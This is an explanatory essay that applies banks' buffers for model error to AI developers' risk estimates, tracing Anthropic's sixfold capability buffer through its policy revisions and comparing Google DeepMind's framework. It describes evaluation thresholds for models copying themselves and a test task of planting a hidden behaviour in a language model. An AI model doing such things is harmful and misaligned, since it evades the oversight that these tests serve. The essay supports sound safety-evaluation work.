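# Applying bank-style buffers for model uncertainty to AI risk estimates

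## How banks allow for errors in their own risk models

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much money they could lose, and both banks and their regulators assume that those models contain undiscovered errors. They therefore act on a figure worse than the model's best estimate. Regulators triple some of the figures that banks calculate, set minimums that apply even when a bank's model produces a lower figure, and order particular banks to hold more capital than their own calculations require. A buffer is any deliberate gap between the best estimate and the figure someone acts on.

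AI developers now publish estimates of how likely it is that one of their models will help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and how bad the result would be. Like banks' risk models, their methods are imperfect, but the developers have far less experience to check them against and mostly decide for themselves how much to allow for error. Banks add a margin for error, and someone else often sets its size. Whether this practice could make AI risk estimates more disciplined depends on how the banks' margins work and what conditions they require.

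### Capital and the losses it covers

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, mostly deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is called capital. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the owners lose $5 and every depositor can still withdraw in full. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the owners lose all $8 and the depositors, or the public fund that insures them, are $2 short. Regulators therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital for the risks they run. Danielsson (2025), in *Financial Risk Forecasting*, calls it the most important regulatory tool.

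How much capital a bank needs depends on its loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible loss over a fixed period. *Basic Concepts and Techniques of Risk Management* (Haugh, 2016) defines loss as the fall in a portfolio's value from one date to the next, so losses are positive numbers. Most of the distribution consists of small losses and gains, with a thin tail of very large losses. A bank can cover ordinary losses from the interest it charges, and it holds capital to cover the losses in the tail.

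Value-at-risk is the usual way to mark a point in that tail. For example, if a bank's ten-day value-at-risk at the 99th percentile is $100, the bank expects to lose more than $100 in only one ten-day period out of a hundred (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997, *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*).

A bank can't observe its loss distribution directly, so it estimates the distribution with a model, which may be wrong. US supervisors' guidance of April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, essentially defines model risk as the chance of harm from decisions that rest on a wrong or misused model. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, adopted the same text in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which carries that text, traces model risk to two main causes. The model may contain fundamental errors, or a bank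 may use a sound model for something it wasn't designed for. For example, a model of mortgage defaults that fits ten calm years well can mislead a bank that applies it to a new kind of mortgage.

The errors tend to be worst for rare, extreme losses, which are the ones banks most need capital to cover. Many early value-at-risk models assumed that returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, but large market losses happen much more often than it predicts. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) tested such a model on 500 random portfolios of US stocks over 1,000 trading days. Losses should have exceeded the model's 99 percent figure on 10 days, but on average they did so on about 16. They should have exceeded the 99.95 percent figure on 0.5 days, but did so on about 3.6, seven times as many. *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*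 (Jorion, 2002) found the same bias in two decades of data on US stocks, bonds and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Deutschmark. Losses exceeded the normal model's 99 percent figure on 1.5 to 1.9 percent of days, instead of the expected 1 percent.

Capital does four things. It absorbs losses, like the $5 above. It puts a price on risk-taking. If owners expect a return of 10 percent a year and depositors accept 3 percent, each dollar of capital costs the bank 7 cents a year more than a dollar of deposits, so a loan that needs $8 of capital must earn 56 cents a year more than a loan that needs none. Capital also limits exposure. With $8 of capital and an 8 percent requirement, a bank can lend at most $100. When measured risk rises, a bank at its limit has to find more capital or cut its positions, but a bank with enough spare capital does not. Jorion argues that in the turbulent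 markets of 1998 banks held far more capital than the rules required, so the rules could not have forced them to sell. Finally, capital gives the supervisor time to act. A bank whose capital has fallen from $8 to $5 is in trouble but still solvent, and its supervisor can stop dividends, demand a recovery plan or arrange a sale before depositors lose anything.

A measure can perform some of capital's four functions without the others. A tax on risky loans, for example, would put a price on their risk but would not absorb losses. Anyone who proposes a counterpart to capital in another field has to show which of the four functions it performs.

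### Five ways to add a buffer

A margin of conservatism is an amount that a bank adds to a single estimate to allow for known flaws and statistical error. If 20 out of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, the best estimate of the default rate is 2 percent. A sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, and the bank's analysts might allow another 0.3 points for old records they know are missing. The bank adds both amounts to its estimate and uses 2.7 percent. This method requires at least a few defaults, so portfolios with none need other methods.

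A multiplier scales up a model's whole output by a fixed factor. Under the market-risk rules that took full effect in January 1998, a bank set its capital requirement by averaging its ten-day value-at-risk over the previous sixty trading days and multiplying the average by at least three. The factor could rise to four if the bank's model did badly in backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what then happened. Under the test Hendricks and Hirtle describe, the bank counted the days in a 250-day trading year on which its loss exceeded the model's one-day figure. Up to four such exceptions left the factor at 3.00. Five raised it to 3.40, six to 3.50 and seven to 3.65.

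An output floor sets a minimum for a requirement, whatever figure the bank's own model produces. It exists because regulators let banks use their own models. The Deutsche Bundesbank's *Banks' internal risk management models and their prudential recognition* (1998) explains that, for market risk, banks that met certain conditions could use internal models instead of the standardised methods that supervisors prescribe. The final Basel III rules, the current international standard from the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, set the floor at 72.5 percent of the standardised figure. If the standardised method gives $100 million and the bank's models give $60 million, the bank must use $72.5 million. If its models give $80 million, the floor changes nothing. The floor applies to the bank's total, so higher figures elsewhere can offset a suspiciously low figure for one portfolio. A floor also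 requires a second, cruder way to calculate the same quantity, which the bank cannot influence.

A supervisory add-on is an extra capital requirement that a regulator imposes on one firm because it distrusts that firm's risk estimate. Suppose the general minimum is 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $1 billion of them needs $80 million in capital. A supervisor who thinks the bank's models understate its losses on commercial property might add 1.5 percentage points, raising the requirement to $95 million. The supervisor sets the size of the add-on by judgement rather than by formula, and that judgement matters because the supervisor can enforce it.

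The last device is to act on the worst result from a set of models that the evidence does not exclude. If three defensible models put the possible loss at $80, $100 and $170, the bank prepares for $170. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, turn this into a measure by dividing the worst figure in the set by the figure from the bank's chosen model and subtracting one. If the chosen model gives $100, the measure is 0.7, and the bank would have to multiply its figure by 1.7 to cover the worst case. Adding models to the set can raise this measure but never lower it. So the method still requires judgement, but about which models are credible enough to include rather than how big the buffer should be.

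### Where the multiplier of three comes from

Bankers disliked the factor of three more than any other part of the 1998 rules. Some argued that a bank with a demonstrably accurate model should face a factor of one. Hendricks and Hirtle, both then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, answered that even a perfect value-at-risk figure is too small to serve as capital. Losses would exceed it in about one ten-day period in a hundred, or roughly once every four years, and a banking system that used up its market-risk capital that often could be highly unstable. Supervisors could have asked for a more extreme percentile, such as the 99.999th, but losses of that size are too rare for anyone to check the estimate. It would have given a false sense of precision, which a crude factor avoids. The supervisors settled on three after comparing value-at-risk figures with banks' actual trading results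 and looking at banks' own stress tests.

According to Danielsson and colleagues, people regarded the number as a somewhat arbitrary political compromise until a mathematical rationale appeared. In 1997 G. Stahl, writing in the magazine *Risk*, asked how large a bank's error could be if it got the shape of the loss distribution completely wrong. The version of the argument that gives three is as follows.

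Write σ for the standard deviation of the portfolio's gains and losses over the period, the usual measure of how widely they spread. Assume that the average is zero, which is reasonable over a few days. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation, however odd its shape. It states that the probability of landing k or more standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is at most

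1/k².

Now suppose that the distribution is symmetric, so that a large loss is exactly as likely as an equally large gain. Half of that probability then belongs to the losses:

P(loss of kσ or more) ≤ 1/(2k²).

Value-at-risk at the 99th percentile is the loss with a 1 percent chance of something worse. Setting 1/(2k²) equal to 0.01 gives k ≈ 7.07, so the 99 percent value-at-risk of any symmetric distribution cannot exceed 7.07σ. A bank that assumes a normal distribution uses 2.33σ. The upper limit is 3.03 times that, so a bank that triples its normal value-at-risk covers almost exactly the largest value-at-risk that any symmetric distribution with the same σ could have.

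The result changes with the assumptions. Barrieu and Scandolo present Stahl's argument without assuming symmetry, and the plain inequality then gives 10σ and a ratio of about 4.3. They also point out that this bound is looser than necessary because it counts gains as well as losses, and that Cantelli's one-sided inequality gives the sharp bound of 9.95σ. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) assumes that the distribution has a single peak instead of assuming symmetry, which lowers the bound to 6.59σ.

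| What the bank assumes about the shape of its losses | Largest possible 99% value-at-risk | Ratio to the normal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain Chebyshev) | 10σ | 4.3 |
| Nothing (sharp one-sided bound) | 9.95σ | 4.3 |
| Symmetric | 7.07σ | 3.0 |
| Single peak | 6.59σ | 2.8 |
| Normal | 2.33σ | 1 |

Mercadier and Strobel conclude that the multiplier could be between two and three. They checked their bound against daily returns for 1,748 firms in 44 countries, making more than ten million comparisons for each of two window lengths. The observed value-at-risk never exceeded the bound.

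The ratio also depends on how rare an event the bank wants to cover. The symmetric version gives a factor of 1.9 at the 5 percent level, three at 1 percent, 7.2 at one in a thousand, and 19 at one in ten thousand. The rarer the event, the more a bank that doesn't know the shape of the distribution has to allow for error.

Danielsson and colleagues objected instead to the incentives. Their method estimated extreme losses far better than the normal model, yet a bank that adopted it would have faced the same fixed factor of three as a bank with a poor model. They thought the fixed part was so high that it outweighed the reward for good backtests, and proposed lowering it and widening the variable part.

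In the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks' losses were significantly higher than the capital that the rules required, according to *Asset Allocation under the Basel Accord Risk Measures* (2013). The critics of the 1990s therefore seem to have been wrong about the size of the buffer, though their point about incentives still holds. A factor of three can fail because its derivation allows for a wrong distribution shape but assumes that the bank's estimate of σ is correct. If the true σ is three times that estimate, the tripled figure covers only 2.33 true standard deviations, which leaves no buffer for a wrong shape. Value-at-risk models that relied on recent market data gave low figures in the boom, when markets had been quiet, and high ones in the crisis, the reverse of what a regulator wants. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second charge, which banks calculate from a twelve-month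 period of severe market stress, with its own multiplier of at least three. It later replaced value-at-risk as the main measure with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a given percentile. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (2018) gives that percentile as the 97.5th.

### What these devices need

Backtesting only works with many outcomes, and even the 250 or so that a trading desk produces each year are few. By Hendricks and Hirtle's figures, a perfectly accurate model has a 10.8 percent chance of producing more than four exceptions in a year and drawing an undeserved penalty. It is more worrying that a bad model can escape one. By the same binomial arithmetic, a model whose 99 percent figure is exceeded on 2 percent of days, twice as often as it should be, has about a 44 percent chance of producing four exceptions or fewer and drawing no penalty. Supervisors would have preferred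 to test the ten-day figures that determine capital, but a year contains only 26 ten-day periods, too few to tell a good model from a bad one. They therefore test one-day figures as a proxy.

Banking losses are also measured in money, so a dollar of capital cancels a dollar of loss, and a single capital requirement can be used to absorb losses, price risk and limit lending. A supervisor with legal power enforces the requirement. Banks have a standing reason to choose models that produce low figures, and they would shrink the buffer if they could set its size themselves. Under the 1998 rules, a bank had to show that its risk measurement system was conceptually sound, keep a risk control unit independent of the traders, and submit to independent review by auditors.

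### What US supervisors now say about conservatism

The 2011 guidance is the closest thing in US supervision to a general theory of margins for model error. It accepts "informed conservatism" in a model's inputs, design or outputs as an effective tool, "though not an excuse to avoid improving models", and lets banks hold extra capital against model risk. But it warns that an adjustment that looks conservative may not be. Picking an extreme point on a modelled distribution gives no protection if the distribution itself is wrong, which is the mistake in the σ example above. The guidance also warns that conservative assumptions may not stay conservative, and that too much conservatism leads the people who use a model to ignore its output. It expects a bank that claims to be conservative to define and measure its conservatism and to be able to justify the claim to those users.

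The FDIC guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Under the guidance, a bank that lacks the data to validate a model before use should document this, tell the model's users and senior management, and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls.

On April 17, 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7 and describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis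 but omits the word "conservatism" and the capital cushion. What remains is a remark that a model which no longer performs as expected may warrant "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", and a similar one about models that banks buy from vendors. An overlay is a correction, in either direction, that staff apply to a model's output. The new guidance mostly describes what "sound practice" involves, whereas the 2011 guidance stated what banks "should" do.

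The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act where poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new guidance does not change the capital rules and their multipliers, which are separate regulations. It does drop the general advice about when a margin is genuine, which is the part an outsider would most want to adopt.

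The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their own risk management for these models, and the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. The exclusion concerns AI that banks use as a tool, so it doesn't directly apply to a developer's estimate of the danger from its own model. Still, supervisors with long experience of model error have chosen not to apply their general principles to this kind of model for now.

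### Why an AI risk estimate is also a model's output

AI developers judge danger mainly through capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in widely used software. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer, or a rule that binds it, requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, monitoring of its use, and security against theft of the model. Because thorough tests take time and new models come quickly, developers also use effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods, to estimate roughly how far capability has moved since the last test.

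Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose that a model solves 30 out of 100 hacking tasks when testers just ask it to, and 55 when they give it better tools, more attempts and some specialised training. If the threshold is 50, the model is below it in the first test and above it in the second. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, as assuming normally distributed returns does for a bank. The direction of the error is known, which is the best argument for adding a margin on one side.

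A developer's risk estimate is its stated judgement, in numbers or words, of how likely and how severe a harm from its AI model is. The 2011 guidance described a model as having three components: one takes in data and assumptions, one turns them into estimates, and one reports the estimates in a usable form. An AI risk estimate has all three. The inputs are test scores and expert opinions. A chain of reasoning connects these to real-world events by estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, how much it would help them, and how often the safeguards would stop them. The result is reported as a probability or a phrase such as "very low". The 2011 definition explicitly covered methods based entirely on expert judgement, provided that the output was a number. The guidance still called for a rigorous control process for purely verbal judgements.

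Every step in the estimate can be wrong, and the errors multiply. If a developer's figures for the number of attempts, the help the model gives and the failure rate of the safeguards are each half of the true value, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight. A developer can just as easily misuse a sound method, for instance by taking a score from short, tidy laboratory tasks as evidence of what a determined group could do in six months. The banks' arithmetic can't be applied directly to correct these errors, because Stahl's bound needs a standard deviation. A bank estimates this from hundreds of daily results, but nobody has one for a catastrophe that has not happened. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank in that position was to admit that validation was impossible and rely on other controls, which for an AI developer would be the safeguards.

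## Anthropic's sixfold capability buffer, 2023 to 2026

One early buffer for AI was measured in training computation instead of losses, so it did not need data on past catastrophes. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about when it would stop training or releasing models. Anthropic aimed to set the warning thresholds on its danger tests so that a model would reach them at about one sixth of the effective compute at which the company would become concerned. It dropped the sixfold figure thirteen months later. In 2026 it also dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

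### How the alarm worked

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The definition included anything a model could do after further work costing up to 1 percent of its original training, such as better prompts, software tools or fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what the company's security measures could handle.

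A model's abilities keep growing between tests during training, and thorough tests are slow. Anthropic therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It set the warning threshold below the level of concern, aiming for a gap of 6x in effective compute. Because this gap was wider than the 4x testing interval, training could continue while staff ran the tests.

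Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks for self-copying, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. They included adding an administrator's page to an existing web framework and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. The model could spend about $1,000 of computing on each attempt. It passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve a model with a 10 percent success rate. The model triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks.

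These rules lean towards caution, but less than they seem to. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If its success rate is the same on all five tasks, it passes three or more of them about 77 percent of the time, so the alarm would miss it almost one time in four.

Anthropic called the 50 percent mark conservative and said the mark implemented the buffer, but did not explain why passing half the tasks should correspond to one sixth of the dangerous amount of compute. Showing this would have required testing models of several sizes and measuring how quickly the pass rate rose. Anthropic had not yet published any pass mark for biological and cyber misuse.

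### Six divided by four

If concern begins at an effective compute of T, the alarm is at T/6, or about 0.17T. A model just under the alarm can grow fourfold before the next test, reaching 4 × T/6, or about 0.67T. That leaves a factor of 1.5 between the model and T.

Everything else that can go wrong has to fit inside that 1.5. Write B for the buffer and k for the growth in effective compute between tests. Write p for any gain from better prompting, tools or fine-tuning that the compute measure misses. Write e for the shortfall in elicitation at the last test, so that e is 2 if the testers drew out only as much ability as a skilled user would get from a model with half the compute. The model stays below T as long as

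k × p × e ≤ B.

With B = 6 and k = 4, the product of p and e cannot exceed 1.5.

The banks' multiplier of three allows for error in a measurement. Most of Anthropic's sixfold buffer allowed for growth between tests, which left a factor of only 1.5 for error. Testing at every doubling of compute would have raised that factor to 3, as much as doubling the buffer would have. Anthropic mentioned this testing interval as an option for more dangerous models.

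The 1.5 also had to cover tests on half-trained models, which can perform badly because they have not had their final fine-tuning. Anthropic's definition of effective compute included better fine-tuning, but the company planned to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text in a test set. Those measures don't capture gains from a better prompt or access to a web browser, so p can be well above 1.

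### What better prompting and tools are worth

Three months after Anthropic published the policy, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023) estimated p in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training and expressed each one's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise the score by the same amount. If a search tool raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and a model without the tool would need five times the training compute to reach 50, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

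Most of the surveyed techniques were worth more than 5x, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A single 5x technique that Anthropic's testers had overlooked would have been more than three times the factor of 1.5.

These figures overstate the problem for Anthropic, however. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running experiments, and a technique that gives a 5x gain on one benchmark may give little on another. Anthropic also promised to test with techniques close to the best it knew, so only new or overlooked ones would use up the buffer.

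Anthropic later published a yearly rate, which is more useful. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) estimates how fast leading models advanced from about 2018 to May 2024. Training compute grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms were equivalent to another 2.8x, and improvements after training were equivalent to a further 3x. These multiply to about 35x a year. The 3x is the least well supported of the three figures, and Anthropic labelled it an informal estimate.

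Improvements after training, at 3x a year, would use up a factor of 1.5 in a little over four months, so the original three-month interval was just short enough. The table applies these rates to a model that was just under the alarm at its last test.

| What happens before the next test | Combined growth | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Three months at the average pace of 35x a year | 2.4x | 0.41T |
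| A fourfold rise in compute and nothing else | 4x | 0.67T |
| A fourfold rise, plus three months of post-training gains | 5.3x | 0.88T |
| Six months at the average pace | 5.9x | 0.99T |
| A fourfold rise, plus six months of post-training gains | 6.9x | 1.15T |
| A fourfold rise, plus an overlooked technique worth 5x | 20x | 3.3T |

By Anthropic's own estimate, the sixfold buffer equaled about six months of average progress. At double that pace, it would last three months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared, based on the models it expects to build, that its threshold for such a doubling had been met.

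Anthropic used up some of the margin in the first year. An October 2024 review in its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) found that staff had finished one round of tests three days late, which adds only about 3 percent at growth of 35x a year. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques of this kind, so leaving them out was a shortfall in e, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

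Anthropic's most important admission was that, in one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish a 6x gap. They could not confidently predict the gap with their techniques, so they relied on observation and rough forecasts. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale. It may well have been right, but outsiders could not check whether the buffer was 6x, 3x or 12x.

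### Rewriting an alarm after it sounds

Under version 1.0, when a model tripped the alarm, Anthropic would switch on the security measures for the next level and continue if those measures were ready. If they were not, it would pause training and analyse the model. Under rule 2a, if staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, meaning that the gap was really wider than 6x, and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, they could write new tests and resume training.

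Some rule like this was necessary because harmless models will often trigger a warning threshold set far below the danger point, and the tests of 2023 were first drafts. Under Rule 2a, Anthropic had to update the published policy before training resumed, with approval from its board after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy.

Banks recalibrate their models too, but under the 1998 rules a bank could not get its multiplier lowered below three, and its new model was still tested against the next 250 days of trading results. Under rule 2a, the company that wanted to continue training decided whether its own alarm was too sensitive, and no series of later results would show whether it had decided correctly.

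Such a rule can also shrink the average buffer unintentionally. Suppose Anthropic has two tests and aims for a 6x gap in both, but one really has a gap of 12x and the other 3x. The first triggers early, so staff investigate and correct its gap to 6x. The second doesn't trigger when it should, so nobody investigates. The geometric mean of the two gaps falls from 6x to about 4.2x. Anthropic did have rules for tests that triggered too late, but they applied only after a test had failed. If a model had already passed the next level during training, staff would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. If they had underestimated a released model, they would stop offering it to new customers.

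Rule 2a also required staff to judge whether the gap was wider than 6x, and by October 2024 Anthropic had admitted that it could not do this with confidence. By the standard of the 2011 guidance for US banks, Anthropic had defined a conservative buffer without measuring it.

### From six to "sufficiently far"

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to predict precisely what buffer to require. It therefore dropped the 6x figure and required informal estimates of how much test results would improve with further training and research. It also replaced the 1 percent budget for elicitation with a promise to match the effort expected from real adversaries.

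Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for a full round of tests but extended the calendar limit from three months to six. Staff had found that the three-month cycle led them to test often at the expense of testing well, which is a reasonable complaint because rushing a test increases e. But the longer interval needed a bigger buffer. On Anthropic's own estimate that post-training gains add 3x a year, a fourfold rise plus six months of those gains comes to 6.9x. The new tests could also take about a month to complete. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure just as it became too small, although it gave a different reason.

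Under version 1.0, training could continue as long as the alarm had not gone off. Version 2.0 improved on this by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. If they couldn't, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Some headroom also remained, but without a number attached. Staff had to allow for someone stealing a model or fine-tuning it in the months after a test. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated executive, could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise.

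Critics objected that the trigger had moved from a test score to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose company earns money by releasing models. Defenders replied that the original tests were only placeholders that Anthropic could rewrite anyway, and that staff had to make a case before the executives ruled on it. The defenders are right that version 1.0 was less strict than it looked. Still, an outsider can check a stated 6x against a stated interval, as the table above does, but cannot check "sufficiently far" in the same way.

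Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, and neither restored a numerical buffer. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research into two. It also dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

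### Google DeepMind's buffer without a number

Google DeepMind adopted a similar design in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised "early warning evaluations" with an adequate "safety buffer" below each capability threshold, which it called a critical capability level.

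DeepMind did not give the size of its buffer, but its testing interval implies a minimum. A model just below the alarm threshold could grow sixfold before the next test, so the buffer had to be more than 6x. Three months of post-training gains at 3x a year raised that minimum to about 7.9x, so Anthropic's sixfold buffer would have been too small for DeepMind's testing schedule.

In a February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind called the trigger an "alert threshold" and said it might test more often, or move the threshold, if progress became too fast for the buffer. Linking the margin to the pace of progress is better than using a fixed 6x, and it resembles how a bank's multiplier rises with its exceptions. But Google DeepMind decides for itself when its buffer has become inadequate, while a bank's multiplier follows a published scale.

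The alert threshold has worked as a warning at least once. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework. These give staff more points to test against, but they do not determine how far below a critical level the alert threshold should be.

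### Competition and the 2026 rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so that its rivals' behaviour could not excuse its own. It wanted to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". It would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

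By version 2.2 the exception was much wider. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because it would add little to the risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, 2026, made competition the basis of the policy. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but each has reason not to act alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace,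 and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose, hypothetically, that four developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a strict buffer would cut that to 0.2 percent. If all four adopt the buffer, the total risk falls from about 4 percent to 0.8 percent. If only one does, the total falls to about 3.2 percent, and that developer bears all the losses from the delay. But if its customers move to the other three, and those developers speed up as a result, their combined risk could rise by more than 0.8 points, leaving the total higher than if no one had adopted the buffer. The disagreement is therefore partly about how strongly rivals would react to one company's pause, which Anthropic does not estimate.

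Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing version 3.0. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but tests could not establish whether they had passed them. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might not be able to achieve the strongest security measures alone. The company said it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

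Critics reply that a buffer has to hold when competition is intense, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut it. A promise that lapses when rivals behave badly offers the least protection when the danger is greatest, and every rival can make the same argument. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it loosened the promise in anticipation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the AI companies closely, makes the general complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where he writes that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The original 6x buffer was meant to measure distance from danger, not how a company compared with its rivals.

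Some evidence also suggests that a company acting alone can influence others. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the general method of thresholds and safeguards spread without the sixfold buffer, and Google DeepMind, which came closest to copying the buffer, left out the number.

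Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors in building a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Neither covers the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some have doubtful safeguards. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic remains free to pause at any time, which does not commit it to pausing.

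Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer mostly with disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If a decision to proceed rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer must also examine a report if it covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Version 3.2 of the policy let the Trust request an outside review itself. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, contains no numerical buffer. Like version 3.1, it rewords the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been hard to define, and a buffer can't be measured without a stable threshold.

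| Version | When full assessments recur | Buffer | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 4x in effective compute and every three months | 6x | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | At 4x in effective compute or after six months | "Sufficiently far", no number | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | No number | Promises to delay depend on rivals' position or safety |

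Banks face the same temptation, because a bank with less capital can lend more cheaply than a cautious competitor. The first Basel accord, in 1988, aimed partly to stop international banks from competing in this way. A bank can't reduce its capital on the grounds that a rival holds too little, because supervisors require a minimum from both. Anthropic now makes much the same point about AI in version 3.0, which concludes that third parties with authority over all the leading developers should probably decide whose safety case is adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The requirement matters more than the willingness, given how far Anthropic's voluntary commitment moved in three years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans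 AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI research, which determines how long a buffer of any size lasts.

### Which of capital's functions the headroom performed

The headroom was most useful for giving Anthropic time to respond. A model at 0.17T could trigger the warning while it was still harmless, so staff could finish the security work before it became dangerous, much as a supervisor can step in while a bank is still solvent. Anthropic relied on this when it wrote that it would rarely need to withdraw a released model whose abilities it had underestimated. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which was the closest the scheme came to holding actual capital. The financial promise does not appear in version 2.2 or 3.4.

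The buffer also limited exposure, because if a model reached the test's warning threshold, Anthropic could not train it further until the safeguards were ready. This limit was weaker than a bank's because Anthropic could rewrite the test or the policy, and nobody outside the company could make it stop training.

The buffer also penalized risk-taking, since a developer that neglected its safeguards would face a delay when a model crossed the warning threshold. This gave developers a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters for chemical and biological weapons content. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and rivals have built similar ones.

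The headroom could not absorb losses. If a model passed T and someone used it to cause a catastrophe, the earlier gap between the model and T would provide no money to compensate the victims.

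## Applying stronger safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

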